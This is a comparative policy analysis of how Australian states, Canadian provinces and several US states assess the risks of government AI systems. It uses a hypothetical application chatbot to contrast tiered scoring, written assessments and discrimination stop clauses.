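A more basic limit is that the tests only show what the tool does with a given set of answers, and in practice agencies supply those answers. One official might say that the chatbot influences decisions because applicants rely on what it tells them, while another might say that it only provides information. A useful test would have several agencies assess the same systems separately, then compare their tiers. CSIRO tried the tool with non-technical staff and specialists and found that the new structure was clearer and less tiring,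 but it gives no figures for how often they agreed.

### From 40 hours to 15 minutes

In Digital NSW's interview, Ward said the old assessment took more than 40 hours and the new one takes 15 minutes. The NSW Government gave a more cautious estimate in its launch statement, a reduction from days to less than 30 minutes.

Neither comparison is quite fair, because the 40 hours covered the whole of the old assessment, while the 15 minutes covers only the first 16 questions. The application chatbot would still need privacy, security and legal reviews, which will take far longer than 15 minutes. Most of the time saved is on low-risk uses, whose owners no longer need a week's work and several specialists to show that a tool is harmless.

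That saving could also improve safety, because officials who face 15 minutes of work instead of 40 hours of forms have much less reason to decide that a product isn't really AI. Apolitical says reviewers found the framework demanding for small teams and simple uses, but that complaint fits the old version better than the first part of the new one.

The operational policy that Gliddon reported in August 2026 reduced the work again, because registration now decides whether a use needs an assessment. A mistake at registration can therefore mean that nobody answers the 16 questions for that system.

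### Western Australia's ratings and fixed categories

Western Australia's first version, dated December 2023, copied most of the 2022 NSW framework, including the five risk levels and the placing of a chatbot at midrange, but it covered much more. The WA Government told agencies to assess ready-made generative AI such as ChatGPT even if they used it unchanged, as well as systems they customised or built and rules-based automation. Widely available commercial products were exempt only if staff did not train, customise or prompt them, so no chatbot qualified.

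Western Australian agencies also had to assess their existing systems, while the NSW scheme was not retrospective. iTnews expected far more assessments and outside reviews than in NSW as a result.

A shorter online form (version 2.0; WA Government, 2025) replaced this in 2025. It still applies to systems already in operation and to AI that an agency buys or builds, but it covers fewer everyday products. Predictive text, data analytics software and some common AI uses that have their own guidance are exempt. Agencies can also experiment without an assessment if they use no personal or sensitive information, keep the data in Australia, don't rely on the results for any government work, and don't buy outside AI software or use a free trial.

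The WA Government's template for the form shows how it reaches a result. The project lead first says whether the system involves any of six kinds of use:

- biometric systems, such as face recognition
- education or training that affects admission or grades
- law enforcement and justice
- employment, including recruitment
- safety in critical infrastructure
- access to essential services, such as benefits and health care

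Any of these sends the project to the state's AI Advisory Board, however good its safeguards are. So does storing or processing sensitive government information overseas. The project lead then rates seven residual risks, including discrimination and staff relying too much on the AI. If any is rated medium or high, the project also goes to the board. Cost and funding are separate triggers, as they were in NSW in 2022.

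For the residual ratings, the form includes a grid that combines likelihood with consequence. Suppose the chatbot might wrongly tell a qualified person not to apply, and the team considers that a major harm. If the team calls it "unlikely", the risk is medium and the project goes to the board, but calling it "rare" makes the risk low. The template doesn't attach a frequency to either word, and it lets agencies use their own grids instead. It limits explanations to 100 words on possible harms and 50 on the reasons for each group of ratings. The ratings can take account of safeguards that are only planned.

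The six categories limit the damage an optimistic rating can do, but project leads may not expect them. The WA Government's main web page on the assessment lists only three reasons for going to the board (residual risk, funding and cost). The form adds the high-risk categories and overseas data.

### The Australian Capital Territory's template

The Australian Capital Territory kept the five NSW levels but changed some of their definitions. Its high tier depends on the potential for significant harm, so it no longer includes the NSW example of anti-lock brakes. The ACT Government also added supplier risk to each level, so a product can be high-risk because its vendor could endanger government operations or national security, even if the software itself does something harmless.

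The framework covers generative AI in standard commercial products even if the agency doesn't modify them. It also covers existing systems that nobody has assessed. Other AI features in commercial software are exempt as long as staff use them in the normal way.

The ACT Government's *AI Assurance Self Assessment Template*, an early draft, told teams to "self-assess or submit" to the AI Advisory Group. The final version requires them to do both. Teams therefore have much less reason to underrate a system, because a low rating no longer keeps it away from the group. But the group has to see every project in scope, which is easier in a small territory than it would be in NSW.

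### The chatbot under each scheme

Suppose the application chatbot runs on generative AI, costs well under $5 million and uses no special funding. Its results would look roughly like this:

| Scheme | Basis for the tier | Chatbot's likely tier | Does a review board see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSW, 2022 | Agency's view of residual risk | Midrange | Yes, unless the agency judges all remaining risks low |
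| NSW, 2024 | Agency's view of residual risk | Midrange | Optional, but it needs a pilot and an independent audit |
| NSW, 2026 | Tool, using the agency's answers | High | Yes |
| Western Australia, 2023 | Agency's view of residual risk | Midrange | Yes, unless the agency judges all remaining risks low |
| Western Australia, 2025 | Agency's view of residual risk, plus fixed categories | Depends on the agency's ratings | Yes, if it concerns benefits or health care, or if any risk is medium or high |
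| Australian Capital Territory, 2025 | Agency's view of residual risk | Mid-range | Yes, always |

The 2024 entry is based on the assumption that the agency still considered the chatbot midrange risk after accounting for its safeguards. If the agency instead thought that the new designation for generative AI determined the risk tier by itself, the chatbot would have gone to the committee.

One of the NSW Government's reasons for the high tier in 2026 was the collection of sensitive personal information. In CSIRO's terms, this is a matter of design, so a team might get a lower tier with a chatbot that explains the form and never asks for personal details, although the government doesn't say so. That would be a good outcome, provided that applicants don't volunteer sensitive information such as their medical history.

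### Residual or inherent risk

There is a sound argument for residual ratings. A chatbot that hands difficult questions to trained staff is safer than one that guesses, so it seems unreasonable to put them in the same tier. A lower tier also rewards the team for making its system safer, and reviewers can concentrate on systems that are still dangerous.

Teams tend to be optimistic when they assess their own systems, so a threshold based on residual risk may exempt the teams that most need outside review. Honest officials can also disagree about whether a risk is unlikely or rare, so similar systems in two agencies may end up in different tiers.

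Inherent ratings are easier to check afterwards. An auditor can find out whether the chatbot collected health details, but would struggle to prove that "rare" was an unreasonable guess two years earlier. Officials can still slant their answers. A spreadsheet presumably makes it easy to change an answer and see whether the tier drops. This is helpful if the team then changes the design to match, but it can also be misused to get a lower tier by changing only the answer.

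If every chatbot that helps people apply for services is high-risk, however, the NSW committee could spend much of its time on them. CSIRO must already know what share of its 2,400 cases were rated high or critical, and publishing that figure would give at least a rough idea of the committee's workload. Careful teams may also resent a tier that they cannot lower by adding staff training or better monitoring. NSW partly makes up for this by requiring safeguards, since a high rating brings compulsory privacy and security reviews, but a team that does more than required still doesn't get a lower tier.

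A government can use both ratings for different decisions. Inherent risk is the better guide to which systems outsiders should examine, because the project team has less control over that rating. Residual risk matters more in deciding whether to launch, and by then the outsiders can challenge the team's estimate of it. Western Australia comes fairly close to this for its six categories, where the project goes to the board whatever its rating and the board also receives the agency's residual ratings. NSW could do the same by making the deep dive compulsory for high and critical uses and asking the team to record the risk it expects to remain.

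## Written risk assessments in Queensland and the Canadian provinces

In Queensland, officials write an account of the AI system and its risks, and that document is the main result of the assessment. Canadian provinces also rely largely on written justification, although Ontario's ministries must assign a risk level as well. New South Wales, by contrast, uses short answers to assign a risk tier. Written assessments record reasons that a score leaves out, but they take longer, and two teams can describe the same system in ways that are hard to compare.

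### Queensland's form

Queensland released its Foundational AI Risk Assessment (FAIRA) in September 2024. A few months earlier, officials had described a mandatory framework that would cover automated decision-making as well as AI, according to iTnews' *Mandatory AI and automated decision risk reviews to land in Queensland*. The version they released covered only AI, and agencies could use another method. FAIRA became compulsory in August 2026, except for agencies with an agreed equivalent.

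The definition of AI is unusually broad. It covers any product that its supplier describes as AI, or that users or the public believe uses AI. This makes it harder for an agency to avoid the assessment by relabelling the product. Even a simple calculation like Robodebt's could count if enough people thought it was AI.

The Queensland Government's *Foundational artificial intelligence risk assessment framework* (2024) has three parts. Part A, the "components analysis", uses about 45 questions in nine tables to describe the system and its setting.

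| Table in Part A | What the team has to explain |
|---|---|
| AI solution | What the system does, which decisions it affects, what data it uses and why it is better than current practice |
| Human-machine interface | How people learn that they are dealing with AI, what skills staff need and who is accountable for decisions |
| Inputs | What goes into the system, whether the law regulates that data and how the agency records it |
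| Outputs | What comes out, and whether it leaves the agency before a person has checked it |
| Object of AI action | Whom the system affects, how much, and how they will find out |
| Design inputs | The data and values behind the system's design |
| Sector and context | The rules of the particular field, such as policing, and the controls needed there |
| Broader governance | Relevant national and international frameworks |
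| Monitoring and evaluation | Who watches the system, how they detect bad results, and whether anyone independent has reviewed it |

Some of these questions would be quite demanding for the team behind the application chatbot. The chatbot's answers go straight to the public, so the team would have to justify sending them out unchecked. If nobody independent had reviewed the chatbot, the team would also have to explain why. Other questions are hard to understand, such as whether the output leads directly to "independent action of effect that is regulated by the law".

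In Part B the team works through Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles: wellbeing, human-centred values, fairness, privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency, contestability (whether people can challenge a result) and accountability. For each one it lists the benefits, the risks and ways to reduce the risks. The printed prompts are rather generic; one example is that a system may make government processes worse, harder or less efficient. A hurried team could complete the form by copying these phrases and write almost nothing about the chatbot.

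Part C lists possible safeguards and has nothing to fill in. Some are specific, such as trying a limited preview before a wider launch. Others, such as building a "positive AI risk culture", would be hard to verify.

The instructions call for a team of technical, policy, operational and subject experts and accountable officers to meet in a series of workshops. The team can consult officials in 12 areas of risk, from privacy to corruption, and should tell decision-makers what it doesn't know. Departments may use a simpler process. At Queensland Treasury, the system's business owner completes the assessment and the chief information officer endorses it, according to the department's reply to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025).

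### An assessment without a tier

The team moves each risk from the form into the agency's ordinary risk register, and the agency rates its likelihood and consequence on its own scale. The form does not assign an overall risk tier. The current version of the Queensland Government's *Foundational artificial intelligence risk assessment guideline* accepts that agencies may use different categories, thresholds and ratings, and says that "these variations do not matter."

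That is reasonable inside a single agency, where managers mainly need to know which of their own risks to deal with first. The variations matter when comparing agencies, because one department may rate a risk as high when another would rate it as medium.

Queensland has had less need than NSW for a common risk tier because it had no central board to review high-risk cases. In September 2025 the Queensland Audit Office noted that the state had no central oversight body for AI. Teams should still attach a FAIRA when they submit a project for review under the state's general rules for digital investments. The guideline also links to separate advice on giving a whole system a residual risk rating and recommends reviewing high-risk systems twice a year.

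Agencies could also decide not to do a FAIRA. A template in the Queensland Government's *Foundational artificial intelligence risk assessment guideline* (2024) listed three grounds for this: the agency had a more suitable framework, the system was not AI, or the system already had suitable assurance, governance and controls and needed no further assessment. The third ground is close to circular, since a team would normally need a risk assessment to know whether its controls were good enough. The team had to give its reasons and evidence, but the template had a space for the person who prepared it and none for an approver.

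### What the Queensland auditor criticised

The Queensland Audit Office thought the basic design was sound. It praised the link to the national ethics principles and the attention to vulnerable groups. Its criticisms in September 2025 were mostly about when agencies should use the tool, and on what:

- **Timing.** The government recommended starting a FAIRA as early as possible and using it throughout a system's life, but didn't tell agencies when or how often to repeat it. A national framework agreed in 2024 had recommended reviewing risks between phases such as design, testing and launch.
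- **Existing systems.** Agencies could not tell whether they had to assess systems that were already running when the policy began.
- **Low-risk systems.** Some agencies said that the tool might be too complex for these.
- **Alternatives.** Agencies could use their own ethical framework, but the government gave no guidance on what it should contain.

The uncertainty about existing systems affected the transport department. A year after the policy began, the department had not done a full ethical risk assessment of its phone and seatbelt cameras or its use of QChat, a chatbot for government staff. Both systems were older than the policy. The department promised to complete a FAIRA for each by the end of 2025.

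For low-risk systems, the auditors pointed to threshold tests elsewhere in Australia. In the federal government's pilot, the *Threshold assessment* lets an official who is satisfied that every risk is low recommend skipping the full assessment. A senior sponsor then decides whether to agree. If any risk is medium or higher, the agency has to complete the full assessment, change the project until the risk is low, or drop it.

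### The LITE version

Queensland's digital department agreed with the auditor's recommendations and promised a shorter form, better guidance and a compulsory FAIRA. All three were in place by August 2026. The shorter form, the Queensland Government's *Foundational artificial intelligence risk assessment* (2026), is subtitled LITE, which stands for limited, informed, tested and excluding high risk.

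It begins with ten questions that officials answer yes, no or maybe. They cover matters such as whether the system:

- could expose sensitive data to people who should not see it
- affects human rights, jobs or vulnerable people
- faces the public
- makes decisions without human oversight
- works in a high-risk field such as health, education or policing

A team that answers yes or maybe to any question must complete the full FAIRA. Treating "maybe" as a yes is sensible because teams can't avoid the full assessment by being vague. The application chatbot would need the full assessment because the public would use it.

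If every answer is no, the team writes short answers to ten more questions, including who is accountable, how the trial is limited, how the team will test the system and why it cannot make irreversible changes. The sample answer describes a three-month, $30,000 trial in which a team of four uses AI to simplify the language of government documents.

The screen may be stricter than its designers intended. One question is whether the system produces output involving data that the law regulates. Privacy law regulates personal information, so the answer would probably be yes for a trial that summarised staff emails. The equivalent condition in the form's introduction rules out such a system only if it has had no legal review.

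LITE only partly addresses the auditor's complaint about low-risk systems. It is an optional tool for trials and other exploratory work, and under the form's instructions, agencies must use the full FAIRA for any system they deploy. An agency that wants to keep its document simplifier after the three months must therefore still hold the workshops, though it can reuse the results of the trial. The Queensland Government words its policy a little more loosely, allowing LITE for "low-risk use cases including" trials, which an agency might read as covering a simple tool in everyday use. Under the guideline, agencies should keep the assessment in proportion to the risk.

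The new guideline deals much better with timing. Agencies should prepare or update a FAIRA whenever a system enters a new phase, and review it after an incident or a significant change to the model, data, users or purpose. They should review critical systems at least once a year. But guidelines in Queensland are generally advisory, so while the policy obliges agencies to apply the FAIRA across a system's life, the detailed timetable is only a recommendation.

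The main guideline still has no explicit rule or deadline for assessing systems already in use. The requirement to use the FAIRA for deployed systems seems to cover them, and a major update would trigger a review. But an agency with an old system that rarely changes could go years without a clear prompt to assess it. The auditor had asked for clarity on this point.

The policy is now firmer on alternatives. A substitute must be an "agreed equivalent" and show proper consideration of all the relevant factors, but the policy doesn't specify who has to agree.

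### Ontario's directive

Ontario starts from principles. The Government of Ontario lists six in its Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive, which took effect on 1 December 2024:

1. AI benefits the people of Ontario.
2. Its use is justified and proportionate, and the systems are reliable and valid.
3. Its use is safe and secure and protects privacy.
4. It respects human rights and does not discriminate.
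5. Its use is transparent, and people can get meaningful explanations of decisions.
6. Its use is accountable and responsible, with continuing human oversight.

A ministry applies these in five steps. It first documents the problem and decides whether using AI is justified. It then identifies the risks, assesses them to set a risk level, chooses controls proportionate to that level, and monitors the system and updates the assessment. Putting the justification first is useful because a team that has already spent months on the risks of a chatbot is unlikely to conclude that a clearer paper form would have solved the problem.

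The directive requires a risk level but does not define the levels or attach particular controls to them. It leaves such detail to other documents, including the Playbook, a guide to meeting each requirement, and the Workbook, the form in which a ministry plans, evaluates and explains its proposed system. The directive also leaves later guidance to explain how the rules apply to systems in use before December 2024, so Ontario began with much the same gap as Queensland.

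### From Workbook to endorsement

The Auditor General of Ontario published a map of the steps that AI projects go through. If an Ontario ministry wanted the application chatbot, the steps would be roughly as follows.

The ministry's associate deputy minister and chief information officer would identify the need for the chatbot and state what they expected it to achieve. They would also assess its risks and help to draft the Workbook. In the Workbook, the ministry would have to explain why applicants need AI, what happens when the chatbot gives wrong advice, and whether it works for people who speak little English. The ministry would still carry out separate privacy and security assessments, since the Workbook doesn't replace them.

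After a preliminary assessment, the ministry would submit the Workbook to the AI Executive Steering Committee for endorsement, and the council of IT executives would then decide whether to approve the project. Before launch, the ministry would also have to set up a way for people to ask how the service uses AI. This would not give them a new right of appeal, so an applicant misled by the chatbot would have to rely on whatever appeal the law already provided.

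The last stage on the map is "post-endorsement tracking". The auditor found that the responsible ministry had set no roles, guidelines or timelines for it. The directive contains general duties to monitor systems and report on them every year, but nobody had the job of returning to the chatbot on a particular date to check whether the safeguards in its Workbook existed. This gap matters more for a written assessment than for most other kinds, because much of what a team writes before launch is a promise about what it will do afterwards.

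The auditor also found that the ministry had not prohibited any use of AI, although the province's 2024 statute allows regulations to do so. The European Union bans social scoring by governments and systems that exploit children's vulnerabilities, among other uses. Ontario's committees can presumably turn down a bad proposal, and a ministry that wanted to score citizens on their behaviour would have trouble justifying this under the six principles, but principles leave more room for argument than a ban does. The ministry accepted the auditor's broader recommendation to strengthen its AI strategy, but didn't commit to any bans in its reply.

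The province's privacy commissioner, Kosseim, made a similar complaint to Global News, saying that the government has only "high-level principles". That is a fair description of the directive, but it slightly understates the whole system, since ministries must also complete a form and satisfy two committees.

### Québec and Prince Edward Island

Québec places several separate duties on public bodies. In 2024 the province required them to declare every project or other initiative that would use AI (Gouvernement du Québec, 2024). The law on access to documents requires a privacy impact assessment for any AI project that involves collecting, using or disclosing personal information, and the Gouvernement du Québec's statement of principles for responsible AI repeats this duty. Public bodies must also follow the principles, whose text the minister replaced in December 2025 through the *Arrêté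 numéro 2025-02 du ministre de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2025). For generative AI, they must also apply the safeguards that the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique issued when it ended its suspension of virtual assistants.

The terms of the suspension show more clearly what the province expects in writing. One exception covered public bodies with a "structured approach" to generative AI. The Gouvernement du Québec explained that, to qualify, a body had to demonstrate that it was applying the principles and managing its risks properly, including by assessing organisational and privacy risks. Like the Ontario Workbook, the exception required evidence that the principles had some effect. It reflects the ministry's thinking more than the current procedure.

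Under Québec's rules, the application chatbot would need a declaration, a privacy assessment if it collected personal details, and a decision by the public body's own designated authority. It is simple to check whether a chatbot handles personal information and therefore needs the privacy assessment. But that assessment is not designed to catch every problem. A chatbot that collected no personal details could do well on privacy and still cause a lot of harm by giving every applicant wrong advice.

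Prince Edward Island, Canada's smallest province, has a lighter set of rules. In its information technology policy, the provincial government calls for continuous risk assessment, system testing and shutdown plans. Departments must also ensure clear human oversight, provide a way to seek redress and carry out regular audits for bias. The shutdown plan is a good requirement that many longer documents mention only briefly. But the principles don't name anyone who has to approve a system before a department uses it, so a department could accept all of them and still decide alone whether its chatbot was ready.

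### Free text compared with scoring

Scoring is more consistent than written assessment. Two NSW agencies that give the same 16 answers get the same tier, while two Queensland teams could agree on every fact about a chatbot and still write different risks, then rate them on different scales. NSW officials can still disagree about the answers, which reduces this advantage, but each disagreement is then about a particular question, and a central agency can fix the wording.

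Free-text answers also take more effort, and harmless systems need almost as much as others unless there is a screen at the start, as Queensland now has for trials. The FAIRA's cover page has a space for the total hours spent, so Queensland could fairly easily collect the forms and compare the burden with that in NSW. Some of this time is useful, because a workshop where the privacy officer, the programmers and the staff who answer the phones discuss a chatbot may uncover problems that no standard question would have found.

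Each method leaves a later auditor with a different kind of evidence. She can check a score by correcting any wrong answers and running the tool again to see whether the tier changes. A written assessment tells her why officials thought the chatbot was safe, and she can then check whether the person they named is really monitoring it or whether they ran the tests they described. This works only if the team wrote something specific. "Staff will monitor the chatbot for bias" is almost impossible to prove false, but an auditor can easily check a commitment such as "the service manager will review 200 conversations a month".

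The supplier of Ontario's facial recognition system for online services stated in a test report that its test group was too small. This written record allowed the Auditor General of Ontario to identify the problem and show that the ministry had known, or should have known, about it. But the ministry had not challenged the report, so recording the problem had not led anyone to fix it.

Free text works least well when a central agency wants to compare AI systems across the whole government. Queensland's digital department told the Queensland Audit Office that it would use the compulsory forms to collect data on AI use and risk. It will receive long descriptions and ratings on incompatible scales, and someone will have to read them all to find the most dangerous systems. If every FAIRA began with LITE's ten screening questions, the department could sort the forms first and still read the written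 reasons for the systems that needed a closer look.

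## Assessments that US states require of their agencies

Queensland and Ontario set their assessment rules through policies and directives. Connecticut, New York and Texas have passed laws on assessments, while California puts its main assessment for generative AI in an administrative manual. Connecticut forbids agencies to launch a system if an assessment finds discrimination. New York twice enacted a requirement that agencies stop using such systems, but repealed it both times before any agency had to comply.

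If an agency tests the application chatbot and finds that it wrongly tells 6% of Black applicants and 2% of white applicants that they do not qualify, the agency's next step depends a lot on the state.

### California's form for buying generative AI

California agencies must include a risk assessment with any purchase of generative AI, whatever the level of risk, according to GovTech, a trade news site. The assessment results in a low, moderate or high risk tier, as the State of California's *Do risk assessment and prepare procurement package* explains. The tier depends on the product, its underlying data and how the department wants to use it.

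The California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025) is a 28-page form in two parts. Agencies use Part 1 to determine the risk level and complete Part 2 only if the risk is moderate or high. They notify the department of every assessment, and it may audit a "low" rating if it suspects a higher risk. These audits are a useful check on agencies that underestimate risk, provided the department has the staff to conduct them.

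California agencies use a shorter form with pre-filled categories for ordinary office tools. The California Department of Technology's *GenAI Risk Assessment for General Office Productivity* (2025) requires signatures from both the chief information officer and the information security officer. According to the department's *New SIMM 150 GenAI Risk Assessment EZ Forms*, the agency can go ahead with the purchase as soon as it submits the form. The agency may therefore already have bought the tool if the department later disputes the rating.

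The application chatbot would need an assessment because it uses generative AI. The tier determines how much assessment it needs, not whether the agency may buy it. Applicants would struggle to find out what the agency knew about the 6% error rate, because the completed form is confidential and may be exempt from the state's public records law.

The assessment covers systems that generate text or images, such as a chatbot that drafts letters. It doesn't cover most of the systems that worried California's journalists, including the prison risk scores and the unemployment fraud software, because those predict or classify. A new tool for scoring parolees would not need the assessment either.

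### Connecticut's ban on launching discriminatory systems

Since 1 February 2024, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 23-16* (2023) has barred state agencies from implementing any AI system, whatever its level of risk, without an impact assessment. The assessment must follow the state's published procedures and ensure that the system will not cause unlawful discrimination or disparate impact. Disparate impact occurs when a system applies the same rules to everyone but produces worse results for a protected group. The act covers the courts as well as the executive branch, according to a Connecticut General Assembly summary.

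Connecticut's definition of AI is broad. One part of it, on the state's inventory page, covers any artificial system that can learn from experience and improve when it receives data, which would include the application chatbot.

The act also forbids an agency to implement a system if the agency's head decides, "in such agency head's discretion", that it will result in unlawful discrimination or disparate impact. With error rates of 6% and 2%, many agency heads would stop the launch. But one who thought the test sample was too small, or expected a software update to close the gap, could decide otherwise. A court would probably be reluctant to overrule a decision that the legislature left to the agency head. Agency heads have no such discretion over whether to carry out an assessment.

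The ban covers only discrimination. If the chatbot wrongly turned away 6% of every group, this clause would not prevent the agency from launching it, even though the errors would affect more people.

The ban also works better for new systems than for those already in use. The state's Department of Administrative Services must separately carry out ongoing assessments of systems in use, according to the text reproduced by LegiPlex, a legislative tracking service. Someone outside the agency therefore reviews each system again, which many governments do not require.

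The department also makes an annual inventory of AI systems in use. For each system, the Connecticut General Assembly requires the department to record whether it helps to make decisions and whether it had an impact assessment before launch. Anyone can therefore look for systems launched without an assessment. It is much harder to find out whether an agency head has ever used the ban, because the inventory would not include a system that an agency abandoned before launch.

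### New York's stop clause, enacted and repealed twice

In December 2024, New York's governor signed the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government (LOADinG) Act, which required state agencies to assess automated decision systems. Under a clause stronger than Connecticut's, an agency had to stop using a system, and any information produced with it, if an assessment found discriminatory or biased outcomes (New York State Legislature, *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 403*).

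On 14 February 2025, the governor signed an amendment that removed both the assessments and the requirement for meaningful human review, according to Byte Back, a newsletter on privacy law. The legislature then passed a new version of both that also applied to local governments. It became law on 19 December 2025, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S07599* (2025).

The new assessment was the most detailed of any in the four states. The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 503* required agencies to:

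- describe the tool's objectives and evaluate whether it could achieve them
- summarise its algorithms and training data
- test it for accuracy, fairness and discrimination
- test for cybersecurity, privacy, public health and safety risks, and for foreseeable misuse
- explain how it used sensitive data and how affected people would learn about it

An official responsible for human review of the tool had to sign the assessment. The agency had to repeat it at least every two years, and before any material change that might affect the tool's results. The agency had to test for discrimination based on characteristics including race, disability and lawful source of income, but not age, which Connecticut covers.

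The stop clause reappeared in almost the same words. The agency whose chatbot had error rates of 6% and 2% would have had to switch it off once its assessment found that the results were biased. If the chatbot also scored applications, staff would have had to stop relying on the scores it had already produced. The agency could not have kept using the chatbot while fixing the problem, and its head would have had no discretion to allow it.

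A rule this strict can discourage officials from finding bias. The section didn't define "biased", and nearly every statistical tool performs a little differently for different groups. It also required agencies to outline mitigations for such differences. An official who wanted to keep using a tool could therefore record the gap as a performance difference, with a plan to reduce it, instead of finding the tool biased. The official who had to sign helped oversee the tool, so a finding of bias could also reflect badly on their own work.

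New York repealed its new assessments before they took effect, so it is not known how agencies would have responded. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026) repealed the whole article containing them, which had been due to take effect in December 2026. LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08831* (2026) records that the act became law on 13 February. An online copy of section 503 from late February 2026 still shows the stop clause, with a note that it expires in 2028, but the repeal covers that section.

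The Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act* traces all four enactments and concludes that the assessment and human review duties never bound any agency. The institute is a conservative think tank that opposes the law's job protections, but the statutes support its account of the repeals. New York governors often sign a bill after privately agreeing with legislative leaders on a second bill to amend it. The sponsor's memorandum for the first amending bill cited concerns that parts of the original law were unnecessarily burdensome, but there is little public record of the negotiations.

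New York state agencies must now publish a yearly list of the automated tools they use in employment decisions, and the state keeps an inventory of AI systems that directly affect the public. Local governments and public universities must list their employment tools only "to the extent feasible". An application chatbot would probably belong in the state inventory, but the LOADinG Act no longer requires anyone to test it for bias.

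### Texas and heightened scrutiny

Texas requires assessments only for "heightened scrutiny" AI systems. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964*, in force since 1 September 2025, defines these as systems "specifically intended" to make a consequential decision autonomously or to be a controlling factor in one. A decision is consequential if it has a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether, or under what conditions, a person can access a government service.

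Under the act, a controlling factor is either the principal basis for a decision or something that can alter its outcome. The first part of this definition is circular, because the act defines "principal basis" as the use of output from a heightened scrutiny system without meaningful human consideration. The second part is clearer and much broader. It can cover a score that an official considers along with other evidence, so an agency can't avoid the definition simply by having a person make the final decision.

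Four exceptions narrow the category further by excluding systems intended to perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of completed human work, detect patterns in past decisions, or do a preparatory task for an assessment relevant to a consequential decision. An agency could argue that software which sorts benefit claims for investigation is only preparatory. A parole score also may not fit the definition, since staying out of prison is not obviously access to a government service.

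Because of the word "intended", the chatbot's purpose determines whether it needs an assessment. It needs one if the agency designed it to decide who qualifies, but probably not if it is meant only to explain the form, even if some applicants give up after it wrongly tells them that they don't qualify.

The assessment covers the risks of unlawful harm, the system's limitations and information governance. The agency or its vendor may carry it out. Unlawful harm occurs when a consequential decision illegally harms a member of a protected class, so the term does not cover a system that makes equally bad decisions about everyone. Separate minimum standards require agencies to document security risks, performance and transparency measures before deployment and whenever they make a material change.

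Texas also lets vendors test AI with agencies in a programme that exempts them from some rules. To join, a vendor must submit a risk assessment that addresses potential impacts on the public, a broader subject than unlawful harm.

The Department of Information Resources (DIR), the state's technology agency, can ask for a copy of an ordinary assessment but doesn't have to approve it. The assessment is confidential. The public gets a standard notice about the system instead, and DIR doesn't require agencies to submit completed notices for review, according to GovTech's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work*.

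An agency or vendor that learns of a violation must report it to the state's attorney general, who decides whether to seek a court order to stop it. A vendor that has broken the rules gets 30 days to fix the problem and then, after a second notice, another 30. The agency may cancel the contract only after both periods have passed. A vendor that loses more than one contract this way can lose the right to bid for others.

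The act has no equivalent of New York's stop clause. Its rules on government AI require agencies to assess the risk of unlawful harm and adopt standards for managing it, but they do not directly prohibit the harm. An agency that honestly recorded the chatbot's error rates in its assessment might have fully complied while leaving the chatbot on, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

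A second Texas law, HB 149, bans some government uses of AI outright. Since January 2026, the state's *Business and Commerce Code* has prohibited government bodies from using AI for social scoring. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the law also restricts biometric identification. These prohibitions don't depend on an official's finding about a particular system, so a favourable assessment doesn't exempt an agency from them.

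Texas has moved fairly quickly to put SB 1964 into practice. GovTech reported in May 2026 that DIR's board had adopted the code of ethics and minimum standards in February. DIR had also added questions on heightened scrutiny systems to a regular technology review, and every agency had completed it. California's first survey had a high response rate but a count of zero, so the number of systems that Texas agencies report will be more informative than the response rate. DIR expected to finish its report in the autumn.

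| State | When an agency must assess | Main subject | Who sees the assessment | After a finding of discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Buying generative AI | Product, data and use | Technology department; confidential | No automatic ban; higher tiers need more assessment |
| Connecticut | Before launching any AI system | Discrimination and disparate impact | Agency head; public inventory records whether it took place | No launch if the agency head decides the system will discriminate |
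| New York, 2025 version (repealed) | Before using an automated decision tool, then every two years | Accuracy, bias, security, safety and misuse | Signed by the official responsible for human review | Agency must stop using the tool and its output |
| New York, now | No duty under the LOADinG Act | None | None | No stop clause |
| Texas | Using a heightened scrutiny system | Unlawful harm, limitations and data governance | DIR on request; confidential | No automatic stop; attorney general may sue over a violation of the act |

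### What the states take from NIST

California and Texas both base their rules partly on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the system's purpose and the people it could affect, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers responses to the risks.

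A team that followed the framework would have a good chance of discovering the chatbot's unequal error rates, because it would have identified applicants as the people at risk, tested the chatbot on different groups, and named someone to deal with the results. NIST advises organisations to stop using a system whose risks are unacceptable, but leaves each one to decide how much risk it will tolerate. The framework sets no threshold for deciding whether error rates of 6% for one group and 2% for another are acceptable, so two agencies could follow it and make opposite decisions about the same chatbot.

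States have to fill that gap themselves. California based its assessment on the NIST framework and its own administrative manuals, and sorts the results into three tiers. The Texas legislature told the Department of Information Resources to write a code of ethics and minimum standards consistent with the framework, and added its own definition of heightened scrutiny. Neither state took from NIST a rule that automatically requires agencies to stop using a system.

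New York's repealed section 503 listed its own tests and didn't mention NIST. The section allowed no biased outcomes but left agencies to work out what "biased" meant.

Borrowing from NIST saves states from writing their own method and gives suppliers some common vocabulary. However, "consistent with NIST" is a weak claim about safety, because it describes how an agency manages risk and not how much risk it accepted. The Texas act names version 1.0 of the framework, so a later federal revision might not change what Texas agencies have to do. That gives agencies some stability, but the standards may become outdated unless DIR adds to them.

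### How long the rules last and who can enforce them

New York's assessments are an exception to the rule that statutes outlast executive orders. Each version was law for about eight weeks, while California's assessment, which grew out of the governor's 2023 order on generative AI, is still in use. Both New York versions had delayed start dates, so the legislature could repeal them before any agency had spent money on complying or any member of the public had benefited.

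Texas's law looks more secure. The state senate first passed it by 31 votes to 0 and the house by 104 to 6, and agencies are already working under its rules.

California's method is easier to change. The California Department of Technology's *Technology Letter 25-01* (2025) added sections on safeguards and types of data to the risk assessment and retired a separate reporting form, both without a vote in the legislature. That flexibility is valuable when the technology changes every few months, but a later administration could weaken the assessment just as easily.

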